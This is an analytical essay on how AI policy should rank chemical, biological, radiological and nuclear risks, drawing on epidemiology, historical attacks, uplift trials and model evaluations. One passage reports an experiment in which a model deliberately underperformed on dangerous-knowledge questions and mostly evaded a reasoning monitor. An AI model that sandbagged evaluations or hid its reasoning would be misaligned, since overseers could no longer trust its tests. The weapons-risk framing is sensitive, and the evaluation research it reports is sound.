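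Conditions have also changed since the 1990s, when Japan had no law against making poison gas and the police gave religious groups a lot of freedom. Danzig and colleagues doubt that anyone could now build a plant like Satyan 7 unnoticed, but they add that small, cheap production equipment has become easier to hide.

Aum's record is least useful for judging the risk of a pandemic, because neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin is contagious. The closest Aum is known to have come to a contagious weapon was a trip to Zaire in 1993. According to *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (Olson, 1999), Asahara took 16 doctors and nurses there on a supposed medical mission, hoping to bring back samples of the Ebola virus.

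## Contagion and the scale of biological harm

Asahara hoped to bring back Ebola samples from Zaire that could have been the basis for a contagious weapon. If a disease spreads well enough from person to person, the size of the original release hardly affects how many people eventually fall ill. This is the main reason for treating biological risk as a special case, but it applies to only some biological weapons.

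### How an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. Britton (2018), in *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference*, breaks it into three factors: how often people have close contact, how likely a contact is to pass on the disease, and how long a patient stays infectious. How often people have close contact depends on how they live, so the same pathogen can have a different *R* in different places.

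Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and *R* is 2. That person infects two others, those two infect four, and the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new cases. If *R* is 0.5, each generation is on average half the size of the one before, and the average total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 cases. If *R* is 0, the outbreak stops with the people who caught the disease from the original source. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) shows that when *R* is below 1, one initial case leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *R*) cases.

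The table applies this arithmetic to a city of a million people.

| *R* | Total infections if 100 people catch the disease at the start | If 200 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | About 800,000 | About 800,000 |

In the first three rows, doubling the initial cases doubles the harm, much as doubling the amount of a chemical agent roughly doubles the deaths. In the last row, doubling the initial cases makes almost no difference, because once *R* is above 1 and the outbreak has taken hold, the total harm depends on how many people there are to infect.

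The 800,000 comes from the final-size equation, which gives the share *z* of a population that an unchecked epidemic infects:

*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*).

By the end of the epidemic, a share *z* of the population has had the disease, and each of those people has made an average of *R* infectious contacts. The average resident has therefore received *Rz* such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, a share exp(−*Rz*) of people receive none and escape the disease, so 1 − *z* = exp(−*Rz*). Solving this by trial and error gives a *z* of about 58 per cent when *R* is 1.5, 80 per cent when it is 2 and 94 per cent when it is 3. These figures are poor forecasts of a real epidemic because they assume that people mix evenly, have no immunity and do nothing to protect themselves.

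### Why many introductions die out

*R* is an average, so the first patient may happen to infect nobody. *Approximating the epidemic curve* (2013) shows that, if everyone is equally infectious, the final-size equation gives both the chance that a single introduction dies out and the share of people who escape a large epidemic. When *R* is 2, each is about 20%.

That figure is too low for a disease spread mostly by a few people. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* assumed an *R* of between 2 and 3 early in the pandemic and estimated that about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of the spread. When transmission is this uneven, most patients infect few people or none, and many chains of infection end early. Kucharski, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19*, estimated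 that if transmission varied between people as much as it did with the related diseases SARS and MERS, a single case had only a 17 to 25 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak, so about four in five introductions would die out.

This makes one accidental infection less dangerous than the simple equation implies. It reduces the danger of an attack that infects several people by less, because every chain of transmission has to die out for the outbreak to fail. Kucharski and colleagues found that, with SARS-like variation, four separate introductions were enough to make a large outbreak more likely than not. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* that outbreaks that take hold also tend to grow faster than average at first, since a superspreader has usually started them.

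### Two pandemics and two anthrax releases

Historians and epidemiologists disagree widely about how many people the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed. *Updating the accounts* (2002) suggests about 50 million and says the toll could be twice that. In *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018) estimated 17.4 million from death records in 13 countries and British India, and considered totals above 25 million unrealistic. The higher estimates are more common, but the dispute is hard to settle because many countries' records are poor or missing. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, most of the deaths occurred within four months in the autumn of 1918.

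WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023, while countries reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier trends, so they include infected people who were never tested and people who died because the pandemic disrupted their medical care. COVID-19 killed more people than the 1918 influenza if the lowest modern estimate for 1918 is correct, but the world's population was more than four times as large.

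The best-known release of a non-contagious agent was an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped into the air from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the event from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list that the Russian government had used to compensate families.

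The researchers identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They could work out the daytime whereabouts of 66 of these 77 patients, and 57 of those had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran downwind from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had caught anthrax from another person, although new cases kept appearing for nearly six weeks. Most people in the strip did not fall ill. At a ceramics factory there with about 1,500 daytime workers, only 1 to 2 per cent did.

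The death toll may be too low. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand. The wind also blew away from the city centre, and experts cited in the newspaper Dawn thought that many more people might have died if it had blown the other way or more slowly. Sverdlovsk therefore doesn't set a maximum for deaths from anthrax. A larger release over a crowded district could kill far more people, but it would have to reach each of them directly.

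In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, counted 22 cases and 5 deaths. The patients lived in seven states, but the outbreak spread through the mail rather than from person to person. Twenty of the patients had handled potentially contaminated mail or been at worksites that processed or received it. Sorting machines may have thrown spores into the air, and spores contaminated other letters and buildings along the route.

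Inhaled anthrax is much deadlier per patient than COVID-19. Five of the 11 people who developed it in 2001 died, despite modern hospitals. COVID-19 kills a small fraction of the people it infects, but it killed millions because it infected so many. A developer that ranks biological agents by fatality rate would put anthrax near the top and could underrate a milder disease that spreads between people.

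### Dividing the risks by contagion

Anthrax, botulinum toxin and ricin have an *R* of effectively zero, meaning that they almost never spread from person to person. An AI policy that gives priority to all biological risks because of pandemics therefore includes agents that can't cause one. The alternative is to put contagious pathogens in a separate class and treat other biological agents much like chemical agents.

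Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) offers some support for this division. The company's first reason for concentrating on biology is that a viral attack could spread far beyond its target, unlike weapons with more local effects. That reason doesn't cover anthrax. Its other reason is that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard laboratory kits and widely available equipment have removed some material barriers that once protected people. This second reason applies more broadly in biology but has little bearing on ricin, which comes from a plant.

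A developer that moved anthrax out of the top class could reasonably still refuse to help with an anthrax weapon, while reserving its most intrusive monitoring and most expensive tests for agents that could start a pandemic. The 66 known deaths at Sverdlovsk exceed California's harm floor but fall well short of the UK's. The casualties from the 2001 letters don't reach either.

The large change in scale comes when *R* passes 1, so being contagious is not enough. Some diseases spread between people, but not well enough to sustain an outbreak. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes their outbreaks as "stuttering chains", which always end, and lists Nipah virus and H5N1 bird flu among the examples. A strict cutoff at *R* = 1 would group these diseases with anthrax, which seems unwise because pathogens can adapt to people. Arinaminpathy and McLean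 found that no number of human cases without onward spread can prove that a pathogen is unable to adapt, and that cases after the first hundred add very little information.

A rule based only on human *R* would also miss diseases of livestock and crops. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of the most important biological risks included novel agents that could start pandemics among animals or plants. Such a pandemic might kill few people directly but still do enormous economic damage.

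Enforcing this classification is harder than making it, because a user who asks about a general laboratory technique may never name an organism, so a classifier can't always tell which class the request belongs to. Aum's trouble in switching between organisms suggests that the practical knowledge needed for different organisms overlaps only partly. Even so, contagion is probably more useful for deciding which dangers to test first than for deciding which individual questions to block.

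### Objections to the division

A contagious weapon can infect the attacker's own side. For a government, or an insurgent group that claims to fight for a population, this is a strong reason not to use one. Many of the attacks in Binder's database took place amid an insurgency, so this risk may deter many of the groups that have shown an interest in such weapons. It doesn't deter a leader like Asahara, who had given up on saving the public. It also doesn't prevent accidents while a weapon is being made. Anthrax from the Soviet laboratory killed Soviet citizens in a strip of land downwind, and if the agent had been contagious, the deaths might have spread beyond it.

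Nobody is known to have started a pandemic deliberately. This is some evidence that doing so is difficult or that few people want to, but it is weak evidence about a rare event. If deliberate pandemics occurred at random at a steady rate, 80 years without one would rule out only rates higher than about one every 27 years, with 95 per cent confidence (exp(−80/27) ≈ 0.05). AI could also change the rate.

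This objection still somewhat weakens the case for putting biology first, because natural pandemics are little evidence that a small group could start one. Anthropic describes AI-enabled biological attacks as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

People also change their behaviour when a disease spreads, and the final-size equation does not account for this. Kucharski and colleagues estimated that *R* in Wuhan fell from 2.35 a week before the travel restrictions of January 2020 to 1.05 a week after. Even a modest-looking fall in *R* can greatly reduce the number of people infected. In the equation, an epidemic with an *R* of 2.35 throughout infects about 87 per cent of the population, and one with an *R* of 1.05 infects about 9 per cent. The estimates of *R* are rough, and the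 range for the later one runs from 0.41 to 2.39.

How well such measures work depends on the disease. In *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023) found in simulations that closing large gatherings greatly reduced the spread of a disease that spreads mainly through superspreaders, but did little against one with the same *R* that spread more evenly. They note that influenza is closer to the second kind. Roberts and colleagues calculated that border quarantine is unlikely to prevent an epidemic unless almost every infected arrival isolates, because each person who doesn't isolate can start an epidemic.

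COVID-19 killed 22.1 million people despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines. Those defences saved lives, and better ones could save more, but they were working against a virus that could infect billions of people.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for a policy that separates contagious agents from everything else. If governments retaliated after a nuclear explosion, the resulting war could kill as many people as a pandemic or more, so scale is no reason to group nuclear weapons with dirty bombs and ricin. But a nuclear disaster grows beyond the first explosion only if governments choose to fire more weapons, whereas an epidemic can grow without anyone intending it. Any case for giving nuclear weapons less attention in an AI policy has to rest on the difficulty of getting fissile material, because the possible death toll is a reason to give them more.

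## What tests of AI models show in each domain

To measure uplift, researchers give some people an AI model and others a search engine, then compare the results. They have mostly done so in biology. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies with human participants, including their own, and nine deal wholly or mainly with biological risk. One of the other two, a 2024 trial by Anthropic, combined the domains and found no significant uplift. Only Gupta and colleagues' study gives separate results for all four types of weapon.

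### One study of all four weapons

The researchers wanted people who knew some science but not much, so participants in the chemical, biological and radiological tests had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. The nuclear test required no coursework, because an introductory physics course teaches little about stealing and moving nuclear material. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and received usable work from 527.

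Each participant played an attacker whose background, target, weapon and budget the researchers had fixed in advance. One group had six hours to write a plan with a search engine, and another wrote one with the AI model. The remaining group used the search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model for four hours on a second day. This design tested whether the model helps people write a better plan from nothing and whether it helps them improve an existing one.

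At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded every plan, without knowing whether a model had contributed to it. The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, people with the model scored higher by at least 10 per cent of the scale and the difference was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold in both comparisons. On a measure running from 0 to 100 per cent, a rise from 20 to 29 per cent would not count, even if it were statistically significant.

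Gupta and colleagues report that only the radiological plans passed the threshold, and only slightly. They emphasize the plans that people wrote from scratch, where the model improved the science. In chemistry, the model came close to the threshold when it helped people revise the practical side of a plan, such as avoiding the police, but it did not improve the science. They found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear plans.

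Each success estimate in the table is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the security specialists. The benchmarks in brackets are rates the researchers worked out from past plots and thefts.

| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery (benchmark) | Estimated chance of 100 or more casualties (benchmark) | Material uplift |
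|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%), for moving stolen material | Not rated | No |

Expert-level ratings of the model's instruction were a poor guide to uplift. Chemistry had the highest share of these ratings, yet people using the model wrote plans that were no better scientifically than those of people using a search engine. The search engine may already have been good enough, as the published literature was for Aum's chemist, or participants may have received good advice but been unable to turn it into a better plan. The first explanation would be reassuring, but the second would be reassuring only until models became better at teaching, and the study doesn't show which is correct.

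### How much weight the radiological result can bear

The radiological plans also beat both of their historical benchmarks, but those benchmarks are low for a reason that has little to do with AI. Of 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently meant to release material, only 3 led to a release. Of 387 such chemical plots, 214 did. A radiological plan therefore passed on delivery with a rating of 7 per cent, while a chemical plan needed 55. If the bar had been 10 per cent for everyone, both domains would have passed, and if it had been 25 per cent, neither would. (The finding of material uplift doesn't depend on these benchmarks.)

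The casualty estimates look too high. Experts gave the chemical plans an 11 per cent chance of delivering the agent and the same chance of causing 100 or more casualties, which implies that almost every release would cause that many. Only 11 of the 214 past chemical releases did, about 5 per cent. Many of those attackers weren't trying to cause that many casualties, which probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

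The definition of "casualty" also differed by domain. The biological scenario required 100 serious infections, while the radiological one required 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation. Many people can survive such exposure, so the result is compatible with the NRC's view that a dirty bomb would kill few people or none.

Before wider release, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological weakness and updated its content filter. The model then scored below the thresholds in a retest, though Gupta and colleagues give no figures. If the fix holds up against people who try to get around it, a developer can address a modest radiological uplift without all the protections it uses for pandemic pathogens. This supports testing every domain by the same method and then varying the safeguards.

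### What the study could not measure

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess whether an attack would work. For the biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of delivery at 7 per cent on average, and the security specialists put it at 25 per cent. On casualties, their averages were 2.6 and 19.6 per cent respectively. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure each time. If they had averaged the two panels, the biological plans would have passed their casualty benchmark.

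The revision test lacked a comparison group. Everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. This flaw can't cause a false alarm by itself, because an alarm requires uplift in both comparisons, but it makes the near miss in chemistry harder to interpret.

The nuclear participants, who played a smuggler with ten times the budget of the other attackers, only had to obtain material and take it across a border. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model could help a state build a weapon. Even the benchmark for smuggling is unreliable, because it comes from 23 known thefts, in 19 of which the authorities recovered the material, and any theft that nobody noticed would be missing from the data.

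In biology, the researchers chose an agent that does not spread from person to person, so the low biological score is evidence about something closer to anthrax than to influenza. The score also does not distinguish a plan that would infect 100 people from one that would infect a hundred million, because both reach the casualty floor. If a model raised the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it would add ten expected deaths per attempt, but a grader working in whole percentage points would not notice the increase.

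The rule for material uplift counts the gain in percentage points, so it is least sensitive where success is rare. A model that raised the chance of success from 2 to 6 per cent would triple it, but the gain of four points would be too small to count as material. A model that raised the chance from 30 to 41 per cent would meet the rule with an increase of about a third. If the first model helped with a much more destructive weapon, its smaller gain could still add more expected harm. A domain in which most novices fail, as biology seems to be, will tend to look safe under this rule.

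### Biology on paper and at the bench

In RAND's 2024 study, the best-known early test, fifteen teams planned a mock biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap that large). The study tested models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's trial from the same period, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

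Later tests on paper or at a computer found much larger effects. According to Gupta and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's 2025 trial found an uplift of 2.53 times from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each group. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so the novices did not get all the help the models could have given.

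In the laboratory, the effect mostly disappeared. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks resembling those needed to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included both no benefit and more than a doubling.

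Results from the laboratory pilot published in December 2025 also tended to favour the AI group, but each group had only five people. Even if four of the five AI users had succeeded and only one of the five others had, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

One explanation for the trial results is that novices lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. This fits what happened to Endo in Aum's biological programme. Alternatively, the models of mid-2025 may not have been good enough, or beginners may not have known what to ask. The trials can't settle this, because they take months to run and analyse and the models change in the meantime. They are still the best evidence that a model's high score on biology questions overstates what a novice can do in a laboratory with its help. None of the eleven studies that Gupta and colleagues list put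 novices in a chemistry laboratory, so they don't show whether chemistry has a similar gap.

### A list of molecules

The most famous AI experiment in chemistry used drug-design software run by researchers, not a chatbot used by novices. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues took software that normally avoided toxic molecules when designing candidate medicines and made it favour toxicity instead, for a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the score threshold they had set. These included VX, the nerve agent Aum used to kill one man, and many apparently new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than known agents.

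The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule that looks promising in a computer model may be impossible to make or may break down in storage. An attacker would also have to get the ingredients, produce enough of the substance without dying and get it to the victims. Aum already had a very toxic agent but had trouble producing and delivering it.

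New molecules could matter more to a state, which might want an agent that isn't on any control list. A known agent is probably the easier choice for a small group because chemists already know how it behaves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can generate dangerous candidates quickly, but it provides little evidence about uplift as AI companies define it in their thresholds. The people running it were experts, and they did not compare the results with what they could have found by other means.

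Gupta and colleagues' chemical results are the fullest evidence here on novices using a general-purpose model. They come from 137 participants, one model and one scenario.

### Which domains the newest system cards cover

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, including its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. The company used four tests to check for that level, all of them about biology. Each has an indicative threshold based on how human experts performed.

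| What the test asks for | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, since a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. On the hands-on knowledge test, the model passes only if its refusals count as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols because models may be reaching the limit of what the tests can measure.

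OpenAI used four tests of biological design for the "Critical" level, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. The model stayed below the threshold on each, but OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary and says they were hard to set. The system card has no corresponding chemical tests. OpenAI uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, as it does in its policy.

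GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI again placed it at High for biology and chemistry. He saw slightly lower scores on the tests for that level and small gains on the harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its tests for both levels under "biological capabilities", in a chapter on biological and chemical capabilities.

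OpenAI added new kinds of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights one in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work without human help, using harmless organisms. In another, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel. Two experts are a small panel, but they were testing for the ability that would matter most for an unfamiliar pathogen.

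Outside testing also emphasises biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61 per cent on virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. Overall, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump. Its most useful finding was that, with the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. All the versions with full production safeguards had also refused every request, but the model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the classifiers. Catching a similar lapse in chemistry would require a chemical test.

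Anthropic's designations cover both chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. The newest automated test that MCNAIR identifies for the novel-weapons threshold dates from May and involves designing RNA sequences, so it is of no use for judging a new chemical agent.

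Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. It doesn't mention chemistry, but it is a summary for customers, so the omission doesn't prove that the safeguards exclude chemical weapons. Anthropic had already explained in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own because it prioritized biological risks.

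Neither company has a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons in its main policy, so neither has to justify a designation for those domains in its cards. Some testing of models for nuclear risk takes place in secret with the US government. Secrecy is less of a problem for radiological weapons, and Gupta and colleagues' result should encourage other developers to run a similar test. That result came from one model, and other developers' models might give more help or none.

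Even a full set of tests could miss an ability that a model hides. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming. The model was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide an ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

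What readers can learn from these tests also depends on how well companies describe them. Researchers have proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with it. According to Gupta and colleagues, no report met the standard in full. The reports came out before the standard did, so falling short of it does not mean the companies broke a promise.

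### Whether a biological test can stand in for a chemical one

OpenAI's use of biological tests for the whole category assumes that models improve in biology and chemistry together. It also assumes that biological and chemical attacks need similar help, which looks doubtful. The four tests in the GPT-6 Astra card are mostly about spotting what went wrong in a biological experiment, whereas Aum's chemists ran into trouble when they tried to turn a laboratory procedure into a factory process.

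Gupta and colleagues provide a partial check because they tested the same model in chemistry and biology. Experts rated 69 per cent of the chemical plans and 19 per cent of the biological ones as expert-level. The chemical plans came near the threshold for material uplift on one side, while biology gave the least cause for concern of all four domains. Someone who had seen only the biological results would have underestimated the model's ability in chemistry. However, different experts graded each domain, and one group may have been stricter. Testing whether biological scores predict chemical ones would also require results from many models.

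For the strongest general-purpose models, using biological tests in place of chemical ones now does little harm at the lower threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat these models as able to help a novice with known biological or chemical weapons, so a separate chemical test would be unlikely to change their designation at that threshold. The substitution matters more for smaller models that score below the biological threshold and for models built for a particular science.

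The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model OpenAI released in October, includes medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities. The eight tests it lists under "Biological and Chemical" risk all appear from their titles to be biological, including virology troubleshooting and predictions about viruses and proteins. OpenAI thus had reason to measure the model's chemistry ability when looking for benefits, and the same reason applies to the risks. Trust-based access controls reduce the danger of a missed chemical ability but don't measure it.

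A biological test is an even weaker substitute when evaluating whether safeguards work. A classifier can recognise dangerous questions about viruses but miss those about nerve agents, however much the underlying model knows about either. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra, which try to trick the model into helping, covers biological, violent and cyber risks. A high refusal rate on those prompts is little evidence of how the model would respond to someone who wanted a chemical weapon.

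## Nuclear weapons, fissile material and the states that might use AI help

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the difficulty of getting fissile material as a reason for leaving nuclear weapons out of their main thresholds. If they are right, a chatbot could teach a novice a great deal of nuclear physics without making them much more able to build a bomb. The argument is strong for individuals and small groups but weaker for governments, because some of them can make the material themselves.

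### Who has the material

*Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) defines fissile materials as those that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Freshly mined uranium can't, so a government has to enrich it by raising the share of one rare isotope, or else produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

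Building a nuclear weapon takes an industrial programme. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides the will to build one, including physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. An AI model might replace some of the specialists, but not the plants.

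The need for fissile material is a barrier to building a weapon, and the plants that make it also tend to reveal a secret programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that making the material produces detectable emissions or requires large facilities, whereas the final work on a weapon could take place in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material.

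The world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an independent panel of experts. Countries without nuclear weapons own only about 51 tonnes of it, less than 3 per cent, and most of that is Japanese plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security* counts 20 countries with a kilogram or more of such material, down from 40 in 2005. More than 150 countries have radioactive sources, which is one reason a dirty bomb is much easier to attempt than a nuclear weapon.

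International inspectors monitor at most a tenth of the world's stock of fissile material, based on IPFM's figures. They look for governments diverting civilian material to weapons, and most of the stock belongs to governments that already have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its inspections "safeguards", which are unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model. Each country is responsible for protecting its own material from theft.

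### Guards and thieves

Some countries have guarded weapons-usable nuclear material badly. Bunn (2012) recounts in *Beyond Crises* that in the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies holding such material, assuming they would protect anything so valuable. One privately owned plant had enough plutonium for many bombs but only one guard, who worked during the day. The commission imposed new requirements in 1973, after the attack on the Munich Olympics showed what a well-armed team could do. By the end of the decade, US sites had to be able to resist a specified level of attack, and officials had begun testing them with mock assaults.

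Other countries have lagged behind. Between 2005 and 2010 an American team visited a foreign site with a large stock of highly enriched uranium and found no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or video surveillance. Bunn blames such weaknesses on complacency. He writes that security in the United States often improved only after a major incident, and that industry resisted each improvement.

Known thefts are still rare and small. Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Illicit trafficking*, with data to about 2014, gives a similar number of cases, totaling almost 20 kilograms. That is about one part in 90,000 of today's world stock, and no single case involved enough for a bomb. With one exception, the thieves were insiders or had insider help, so they already had access that an AI model couldn't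 have given them.

The IAEA's larger database records 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, but only 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use, Nuclear Engineering International reports. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, about 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, and the number of such incidents has been falling. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes that most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine. Such sources might be usable in a dirty bomb, but they can't be used to make a nuclear weapon.

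These records have gaps. Countries report to the IAEA voluntarily, and thefts that nobody notices aren't counted. The people police catch are nearly always sellers, so researchers know little about the buyers. In several cases, there was credible evidence that the seized material was a sample from a larger stock.

The largest suspected theft doesn't fit the pattern of small-time smugglers, because it may have been carried out for a state. Hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium seemed to be missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s. Bunn doubts that anyone will ever know for sure what happened, but thinks the evidence on balance suggests that senior managers took the uranium for Israel.

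The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which the US Congress requested, also finds that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. A terrorist group would need a state to help it, lose control of nuclear material or collapse. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, but it worried that technical information online could encourage groups to look for material. A helpful chatbot could encourage them further, even if its advice were useless without the material.

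### How far knowledge alone can go

The best evidence that knowledge is not the main barrier comes from the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that the physicists had a credible design within about three years. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same.

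The physicists had no AI model and no internet. A model might shorten the three years or let less able people succeed, but public knowledge was already enough to produce a design on paper sixty years ago. James Frank, who helped to manage the experiment, didn't think just any three physicists could have done it, however, because these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also never had to obtain fissile material or build what they had designed.

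The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of the difficulty lies in building the weapon. They emphasise tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Endo lacked in Aum's biological programme. If it matters as much as they think, a country could have every relevant document and still need years to learn the work.

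The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes some of the history. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part, but their laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

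This history only partly supports the argument. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to that rather than to missing skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is stronger for the reliable weapons that most governments want than for the single crude device that might satisfy a terrorist.

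### Where governments have struggled

Iraq had plenty of money in the 1980s and was good at buying equipment abroad, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it still needed time to learn to operate what it bought. When it lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had not produced enough fissile material for even one bomb. International inspectors had largely missed the programme, so Iraq's own difficulties probably delayed it more than inspections did.

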